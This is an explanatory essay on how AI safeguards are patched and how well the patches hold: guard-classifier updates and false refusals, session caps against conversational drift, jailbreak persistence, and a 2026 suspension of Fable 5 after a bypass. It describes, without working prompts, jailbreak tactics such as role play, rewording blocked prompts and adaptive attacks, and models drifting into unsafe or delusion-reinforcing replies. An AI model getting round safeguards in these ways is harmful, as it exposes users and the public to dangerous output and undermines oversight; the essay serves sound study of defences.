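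The XSTest figures suggest that the update mostly made this guard more likely to refuse. By the formulas that Gupta and Tanwisuth applied to system prompts, discriminability (d′) went from 2.8 to 2.7, while the criterion (c) fell from 0.5 to −0.6. If engineers raised the threshold to bring false refusals back to 2.8 percent, the guard would block roughly 79 percent of these harmful requests, slightly fewer than before the update. This estimate uses averages over several trained versions and covers only plain requests, so the guard may still have become better at recognising jailbreaks.

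Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about updates in *AdaptiveGuard*. They built a very small guard on GPT-2 and updated it on ten types of jailbreak in turn, without resetting it in between. After each round, it caught every test jailbreak of the type it had just learned. When they stopped each round as soon as the guard caught 95 percent, it still caught 98 percent on average.

The researchers conclude that the guard also kept its earlier defences, but they tested each type only after its own round, so it is unclear whether the first defence survived the next nine rounds. All the test prompts were harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored just as well.

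A separate experiment did include harmless prompts, but Yang and colleagues reset the guard before each type of jailbreak, so it tested separate updates rather than ten in a row. With LoRA, F1 on 954 ordinary prompts stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value and ended at about 85. When they retrained all of the guard's weights instead, F1 ended at 80. Two-thirds of the prompts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged all 954 would also score 80 on the usual definition of F1. Full retraining may therefore have left a guard that flagged almost everything.

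Sangfor's six rounds are better evidence that repeated updates need not cause damage, because Ming and colleagues retested earlier threats and general competence after every round. Choi and colleagues also used LoRA, so the lightness of the update cannot explain why Llama Guard 3 fared so much worse. Their training data included harmless examples, so including these was not enough to prevent the damage either.

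The amount and variety of the data probably matter more. Sangfor retrains on everything it has kept, whereas Llama Guard 3 learned from a small set in which all the harmful examples were jailbreaks. The damage to the guards that Choi and colleagues trained also varied with how much the jailbreaks had changed the style of the requests. Testing matters too. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after training, and Sangfor refuses to release a version whose performance has dropped too far. Either step would have caught some kinds of damage before release.

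Choi and colleagues suggest giving the guard a memory instead of changing its weights. Each entry describes when to block a kind of request and when to allow a similar harmless one, and the guard receives only the entries that seem relevant. With this memory, a guard based on Qwen3-8B refused 33.5 percent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, down from 56.9 percent. Training the same guard on several types of jailbreak raised the figure to 94.1 percent. Engineers can read an entry and delete it if it causes trouble, which they cannot do with a change to the weights. However, when the memory kept growing during a stream of new jailbreaks, false refusals rose in 11 of 12 tests.

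An automatic update also depends on detecting the failure. AdaptiveGuard learns from prompts that look unusual compared with its training data. When Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's six threats, it never flagged two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so it learned nothing about them.

### Replacing the design

More training helps a safety classifier only if it receives the information it needs, and a classifier that checks only replies never receives the question. Anthropic had this problem with its Constitutional Classifiers and changed their design, whereas it later added a classifier to Fable 5 to stop one jailbreak technique.

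The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and one for replies. Developers wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model used it to generate training examples. To cover a new kind of harm, developers could edit the constitution and generate more examples. Including permitted content in the constitution was essential for limiting false refusals.

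An early prototype was very hard to break, but it was impractical because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it. No participant's report contained answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One report seemed to, but the researchers then discovered that the surrounding software was releasing up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged a reply.

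The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, made the training data more varied and switched to smaller models. They trained the improved pair of classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. The pair increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. Anthropic reports that jailbreak success fell from 86 to 4.4 percent, although a bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak.

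Further testing showed that guards judging prompts and replies separately missed some cases. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic gave the prompt guard the reply as well and removed the guard that checked replies alone, rather than adding a third guard for the missed cases. The combined guard, which they call an exchange classifier, needed no special training, so the improvement seems to come mainly from seeing the prompt and reply together. It took 50 percent more compute to run than the pair.

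To reduce the cost, the developers put a model about a third of the size in front to check every exchange and pass on about 10 percent. This model still accounted for 77 percent of the system's cost, so a linear probe replaced it in the final version. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger guard, and the system combines their scores.

The next table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

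| Design | Computing cost (separate guards = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate guards for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger guard | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger guard | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company also reports that refusals fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, compared with the system published in 2025. They fell by only about a third compared with the separate guards in the table, and the final design refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it.

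The evidence on robustness is weaker because successful attacks were rare. If the final design were only as robust as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would still reveal at most one vulnerability about half the time. The designs also protected different models, and the attackers' rewards and questions changed. The three newer designs together had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate guards. This supports judging prompt and reply together more than it supports any one version.

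No one found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found some universal jailbreaks for the previous design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The two-stage design also limits false refusals when harmful requests are rare. Out of a million requests, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, it would refuse about 400 harmless requests. A system with a false refusal rate of 1 percent would refuse 9,999.

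One drawback of probes is that they work only with the activations of the model they were trained on, whereas a separate guard can check text from any model. Each new assistant therefore needs a new probe, and engineers have to recheck the thresholds, which fits the first prediction from technical debt. Training a probe is fairly quick, though. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training data and found that more did not help.

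## What session caps do about failures in long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft imposed a session cap on Bing Chat, the assistant in its search engine, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Bing Chat's limits

*Bing Unbound* recounts a long conversation in which a New York Times reporter asked the new assistant about its inner desires, and it replied that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or produce replies in a tone it had not designed. It suggested that this happened because a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

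Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the conversation from the model's input. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* justifies the session limit with usage data showing that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

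Users objected, and within five days Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" and admitted that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. Digital Trends (2023) reported a rise to 10 turns per session on 8 March, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported 20 by the end of that month. The cap reached 30 turns per session and 300 per day in June, according to Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

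A Microsoft executive credited the March increase to "steady progress with quality of experience", but none of these announcements gave a failure rate. The model may have improved, or Microsoft may have decided to tolerate more drift. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on its safety measures, lists the cap as a remedy for "conversational drift" and says the company was still evaluating other approaches.

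### When shorter sessions lower the risk

If the chance of a failure at turn t is pₜ, the chance of at least one failure in n turns is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose someone has 50 turns with an assistant, which Bing's first daily limit allowed as ten sessions of five. If every turn has a 0.1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, whether the person takes the turns in one session or ten. In that case, the cap inconveniences the user without making failure less likely.

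Now suppose that the chance of failure starts at 0.1 percent, rises by 0.1 percentage points each turn, and returns to 0.1 percent in a new session. One session of 50 turns then has a failure risk of about 73 percent, while ten sessions of five turns have a combined risk of about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the protection Microsoft would have lost by loosening its cap if the model had not improved.

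| Turns allowed per session | Risk over 50 turns |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 14% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 38% |
| 30 | 49% |
| No cap | 73% |

A cap is much less useful when the risk follows other patterns. If the chance of failure per turn rises for five turns and then stays at 0.5 percent, one long session has a 21 percent chance of at least one failure, not far above the 14 percent for ten short ones. A cap can even increase the risk if the first turn is the most dangerous. With a 1 percent chance of failure on the first turn and none afterwards, the total risk is 1 percent for one session and almost 10 percent for ten.

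So a cap helps only if risk grows with length and a new session brings it back down.

### How behaviour changes over a conversation

There are good reasons to expect some growth. The model's own replies become part of its input, so a mistake or concession in the third reply can affect the fourth. The system prompt makes up a smaller share of that input as the conversation grows, and trained refusals can weaken as harmful text accumulates. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) gives a formula for how many tokens of acceptable output a model produces before it tips into bad output. Earlier text that resembles the bad output makes the tipping point come sooner, while text that opposes the bad output delays it. Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* describes this work, by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, as covering certain chatbots, so it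 may not apply to all of them.

The best-known measurements concern accuracy. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested models on 600 tasks, such as maths problems and short programs, which a simulated user revealed piece by piece. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, models scored on average 39 percent lower than when they received the whole task at once. Most of the loss was in consistency, since a model's score in its better runs fell by 16 percent while the gap between its better and worse runs on the same task more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early, and then rely on that answer even when later messages contradicted it.

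The drop appeared in conversations of only two turns, so even a five-turn cap would not prevent it. It did not appear in a translation task where each message could be handled separately. A pharmacy customer who asks five unrelated questions might therefore be fine, while one who asks about a dose, then mentions a second medicine, then adds that the patient is a child would be at more risk.

The models in that study are now old, but work from 2026 reports similar losses. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions, presenting the possible answers over several turns instead of together. Accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions fell by up to 30 percent on average. Letting a model look up documents does not solve the problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026),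 every retrieval method did worse when the question arrived in pieces, and the strongest method declined the most.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the maths test with the model's earlier replies deleted from its input, and performance partly recovered. This result is some of the better evidence for a reset, because the experiment changed the accumulated text but not the user's messages.

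### Safety under a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured safety directly in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They gave three open-weight models one harmful request for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier judged every reply. The table gives the percentage of replies judged safe.

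| | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

On average, the safe share fell by 47 points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only 19 more over the next 45 replies. Most of that decline would have happened within Bing's six-turn limit, and a 30-turn limit would have prevented little of it.

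Length may not have caused the decline, since repetition, earlier concessions and the user's accumulated messages all increased with it. Blunter requests are an unlikely explanation, because the simulated user's messages generally became less openly harmful while the replies became less safe. But Salmani and Lewis did not send the same late message to the model in a fresh conversation, which would have tested whether a reset helps. The evidence is also limited to two requests and one automatic judge.

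How soon a model fails depends heavily on the user. Cheng (2026) ran mental-health conversations with three leading models in *The Slow Drift of Support*. The models crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the user's pressure followed a fixed script, and after 4.64 turns when it adapted to their replies.

### Evidence that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found no runaway decline. They measured how far three open-weight models' token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that other researchers have used to compare models before and after safety training. They then modelled the change in divergence D from one turn to the next as

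ΔD = a + bD.

If b is negative, a large divergence D tends to shrink and settle around −a/b. The researchers found such levels, about 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. But random noise can also produce a negative b, because an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one. The flat curves are better evidence that divergence levels off than the fitted slope is, but the conversations lasted only about ten turns and tested style and shopping goals, not safety.

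Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, followed 84,540 runs in which a model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The risk of taking the small reward was roughly flat for some models, peaked early for others, including GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B, and peaked twice for still others. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found that an accelerating risk fitted the data better when models answered questions under adversarial pressure.

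GPT-OSS-20B peaked early when the task was to wait for a reward, but kept deteriorating when the task was to refuse a persistent user. A company therefore cannot safely base its session cap on someone else's measurements. The pharmacy would need to measure failures at each turn, using its own model and customers like its own.

### Reminders and other alternatives to a cap

In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations, according to the Ars Technica report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its safeguards. OpenAI did not publish how often this happens, but its admission about its own product is stronger evidence than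 a simulation with small open-weight models.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company has since retrained the model to notice warning signs that build up gradually and to take them into account when answering a later, ordinary-looking request. In internal tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

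A developer can also repeat the instructions partway through. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions a reminder that the company may attach to a user's message in a long conversation, to help the model remember its instructions. Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, which cut divergence by up to 30 percent, though in some cases drift later resumed. Laban and Hayashi had the user repeat the details:

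| GPT-4o | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Whole task in one message | 93.0 |
| Task revealed in pieces | 59.1 |
| Pieces, with all earlier ones repeated each turn | 65.3 |
| Pieces, with everything repeated at the end | 76.6 |

Repetition recovered part of the loss. Putting all the pieces into a single new message recovered nearly all of it, and the 15 models averaged 95 percent of their original performance. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to have the assistant consolidate everything they have told it, then to take the result to a new conversation. They call this a patch too, and expect it to become unnecessary once models handle long conversations reliably.

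*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests an intervention inside the model instead of a session cap. In its case studies, a model drifted away from its usual character as an assistant and began to reinforce delusions or encourage isolation. The researchers limited how far the model's activations could move away from that character, then replayed the same user messages. Harmful replies became less common, and the conversations could continue. Individual cases like these show that the method can work, but not how often.

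### Limits that protect the user

Some limits exist because of what long use may do to a person, even if the model behaves the same at turn 500 as at turn 1. Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, faced several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day. It planned to reduce that allowance in stages and end open-ended chat for them by 25 November. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the ban as in effect from that date. The ban's reach depends on how well the company can tell who is under 18, and Character.AI announced an age-checking system along with it.

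Lawmakers in California and New York have chosen a milder measure than session caps, which is to require reminders. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and suggest they take a break, at least every three hours. New York's law on AI companions requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a person.

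Neither law does much about drift. Someone who sends a message a minute would complete 180 turns before the first three-hour reminder, six times Bing's highest session cap, and the reminder doesn't clear the conversation. A daily time limit also does little about drift if the user can reopen yesterday's conversation. A five-turn cap does little about overuse if the user can immediately start another session.

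The two kinds of limit need different evidence, because a fall in the model's bad replies would not show that teenagers were better off, or vice versa. A company should justify a cap against drift by showing that failures rise with the number of turns and fall after a reset. It should justify a limit against overuse by comparing people who have the limit with similar people who do not, on outcomes such as sleep, distress and time spent with others.

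### Whether memory undoes the reset

Bing's cap relied on each session starting with nothing carried over from the previous one. In May 2023, while still raising the limit, Microsoft announced a move from single-use sessions to chat history and persistent chats. Saved history weakens a reset if the system feeds old text back to the model, but not if only the user can see it.

In the earlier example, ten five-turn sessions had a total risk of 14 percent because the chance of failure reset with each new session. If each session instead began with half of the added risk from the last one, the total would be about 30 percent. If all of it carried over, the total would be 73 percent, the same as with no cap.

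The contents of the memory probably matter more than whether the model has one. A short list of facts should do less damage than a transcript, because models improved when researchers deleted the models' earlier replies. They also did nearly as well as normal when all the user's details arrived in one message. Neither experiment involved a commercial memory feature, and a remembered fact can still be wrong or encourage the model to flatter the user.

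A complete reset is also risky because it erases warning signs. OpenAI now keeps "safety summaries", short factual notes about serious risks that the model can use in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Evaluators scored the notes 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

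The pharmacy could run into the same problem. If a customer mentions having already taken the day's maximum dose and the session then ends, the assistant will have no record of this when the customer comes back and asks when to take the next tablet. The cap could then lead to the kind of bad advice it was meant to prevent, unless the pharmacy carries that information over to the new session.

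## What happened after jailbreaks were patched

The public record on jailbreaks is better than the one on session caps. People have shared jailbreaks openly since December 2022, and researchers can test old ones on newer models to see whether a fix still works.

### The prompts people shared in 2023

Many of the first widely shared jailbreaks relied on role play. They showed it was wrong to assume that a model would keep refusing whatever character a user asked it to play. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those sites had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

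Most of this was amateur work. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The researchers grouped jailbreaks with similar wording. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger groups. Jailbreaks also grew longer during the year, and their length peaked in the three months when OpenAI released major updates. Users may have been adding text to get round each update, although longer prompts were not reliably more successful.

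One highly effective prompt stayed online for over 240 days. A prompt can stay online after it stops working, so the researchers also tested 55 prompts from the largest groups on three versions of GPT-3.5. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy prohibited. The table shows how often the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question asked plainly | With an average jailbreak | With the best jailbreak |
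|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June version was barely more resistant than the March one. In November, 39 of the 55 prompts fell below a 10 percent success rate, yet the model answered the plain questions as often as before. A user who added an average jailbreak was now much less likely to get an answer than one who simply asked. (Many of the questions were mild. In March, the model answered 97 percent of those on political lobbying when asked plainly, but 5 percent of those on illegal activity.)

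The November version also refused simple arithmetic questions when they came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. If so, the safeguard was reacting to the familiar prompt and not to the question, which makes it a clear example of a behavioural patch.

Small changes in wording weakened the patch. Altering a tenth of the words in the best prompt raised its success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 percent, and attackers typically needed fewer than ten tries to beat a prompt's original rate. The patch did better against the average prompt, which succeeded at most 38.8 percent of the time after rewording, compared with 67.1 percent before the update. The patch therefore remained fairly effective against casual users who copied a prompt from a website, but much less so against someone willing to edit the best prompt.

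It also missed some less popular jailbreaks. The researchers sampled 129 prompts from the smaller groups and found three that still worked more than 80 percent of the time on the November version.

A classifier that nobody updates also gets worse at catching jailbreaks, though more slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained one on the first month of a ten-month collection from 2023 that contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. Its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over nine months. They assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier, so this rise came only from changes in what people happened to share. The final miss rate was still low, which suggests that most new jailbreaks resembled old ones. Weekly retraining on the classifier's own labels kept up with these gradual changes, but not with completely new kinds of attack.

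### Retests on later models

In *JailbreakRadar* (2024), researchers repeated a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. From 16 February 2024, all but one of the attacks became less effective against GPT-3.5. A few methods held fairly steady through the updates, and results on GPT-4 changed less overall. OpenAI often changed its models' safety training without announcing it, so the researchers could only guess which changes were deliberate fixes.

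Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 2022–23 jailbreak prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models judged each apparent success by majority vote. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, including almost all of those that disguise a request in a fixed way. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt over repeated attempts.

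GPT-3.5 had a similar weakness in 2023, when its patch worked better on a jailbreak prompt in its original posted form than on one that someone kept changing. Developers can collect a fixed attack and train against it, but an adaptive attack produces inputs they have never seen, so they have to make the model or its classifiers generalise.

Old attacks can also keep working on systems whose developers have invested less in safeguards, since one company's fix doesn't protect another company's model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found in 2025 that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

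### A higher cost of attack

UK AISI's specialists attack AI systems to find universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of this testing, up to late 2025. The specialists found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, and it extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The time they needed to find one varied enormously. The next table combines figures from that report with figures from a talk by Xander Davies of UK AISI.

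| Systems or requests compared | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row is the source of the "40-fold improvement" that the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced. UK AISI links the progress to extra layers of safeguards, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Davies (2025)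 concludes in *State of Jailbreaks* that the gains came mainly from companies' investment in safeguards.

This is good evidence for layering. If adding to a safety stack mostly made it more fragile, the systems with the most additions should not have become so much harder to break. But the improvement is greatest for biological misuse, where companies concentrated their effort. A model that takes five hours to break on that subject may take ten minutes on another.

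The 40-fold figure also compares two different kinds of work. The specialists broke the first system with an attack that was already public, whereas for the second they had to develop a new one. If finding a jailbreak takes F hours and reusing it takes r hours, the average time for each of n people who share it is

F/n + r.

Suppose the seven-hour jailbreak leaks to 100 people, and each needs ten minutes to use it. Spread across them, the seven hours of discovery adds 4.2 minutes each, so the average is about 14 minutes per person. Most of the protection is lost, even though finding a new jailbreak might still take seven hours. A quick patch restores some of that protection by making attackers search again, even if it doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

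Making a gap harder to exploit is therefore different from closing it. An attacker who spends ten times as long on a closed gap still fails. UK AISI's times show only that success took longer. They may even understate the improvement, because Davies reports that the attackers also became more sophisticated over those two years. Expert time will become a less useful measure as software takes over the search. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

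Developers have automated their own searches too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company, UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

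In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI used the same test on four models to measure how many dollars it cost to break each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. GPT-5.6 had failed an earlier test. OpenAI's fixes may have helped, but the attackers and methods were also different. The two models' resistance is best read as specific to this test and its budget.

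### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. The main difference is that Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin", because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should reach them and not the dangerous ones. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

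Two days after the release, Amazon called US officials about a report in which its researchers bypassed the safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

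Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its motives remain unclear. It reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. An export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable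 by about 10 p.m.

The government cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos. Another person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and claimed the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

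David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a similar account in public. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes him as writing that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. It also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That report relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear what evidence the officials had.

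In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and previously known. It warned that if regulators everywhere applied the same standard, they would halt almost all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's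 response did not seem to match the report's contents.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they could not already get. It is weaker evidence of how far someone could have exploited the same weakness, which matters more when the model behind the safeguards is unusually dangerous. The bypass was also a real failure of the safeguards, because the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that they were supposed to block this type of use.

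The best evidence on the wider question is that a long search for a universal jailbreak had still found none by the end of June. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was therefore claiming support from within the department whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had signed the letter ordering the suspension.

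### The fix and the return to service

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still provide some information, but Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company gives no figure for altered versions of the technique.

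The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it announced the fix and promised to reduce it, but did not say how large the increase was.

Because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a programmer with a harmless question usually still gets help. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, someone repeating Amazon's experiment might get much the same result from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards block the request. The patch would matter most if the same bypass could have been used for something that only Fable 5 can do.

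On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and opened a programme for researchers to report possible jailbreaks.

It also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic had told officials the jailbreak was relatively simple. The two sides had no agreed way to weigh these factors in June, which may partly explain why one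 saw a minor finding and the other saw a threat to national security.

### What came back

A jailbreak can recur when the same input works again, a variant of it works, or a new attack exploits the same underlying weakness. The next table sorts the main cases.

| Case | Same input | Variant | Same underlying weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompts on GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Mostly blocked | Often worked | Probably still there |
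| Public attack on a system that UK AISI tested, 2024–25 | Worked | Not needed | Not tested |
| UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Fixed before launch | Expected by UK AISI | Possible, since every round found universal jailbreaks |
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, June 2026 | Blocked in over 99% of cases | No published result | No published result |

Developers are good at blocking the exact input that someone reports. An old input clearly worked in only one case, where it took ten minutes and the system evidently had no working defence against it. It is unclear whether the developer had ever tried to add one. Public jailbreaks therefore remain useful mainly against companies that have not yet blocked them.

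Variants are the best-documented way that patched jailbreaks return, and the GPT-3.5 results are the clearest measurement of them, but those results are old. The 2026 tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 suggest that leading developers now handle fixed disguises well, so an attacker today would probably have to change more than a few words.

The last column is the least certain. When Maddie Stone compared zero-day attacks on browsers, she could tell from the code whether two of them used the same flaw. Researchers who compare two jailbreaks usually have only the inputs and the replies. The unchanged answers to plain questions suggest that OpenAI's 2023 update did not alter the model's own tendency to answer. The repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 are harder to interpret, because each could have exploited a different weakness.

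### Fixes that made no news

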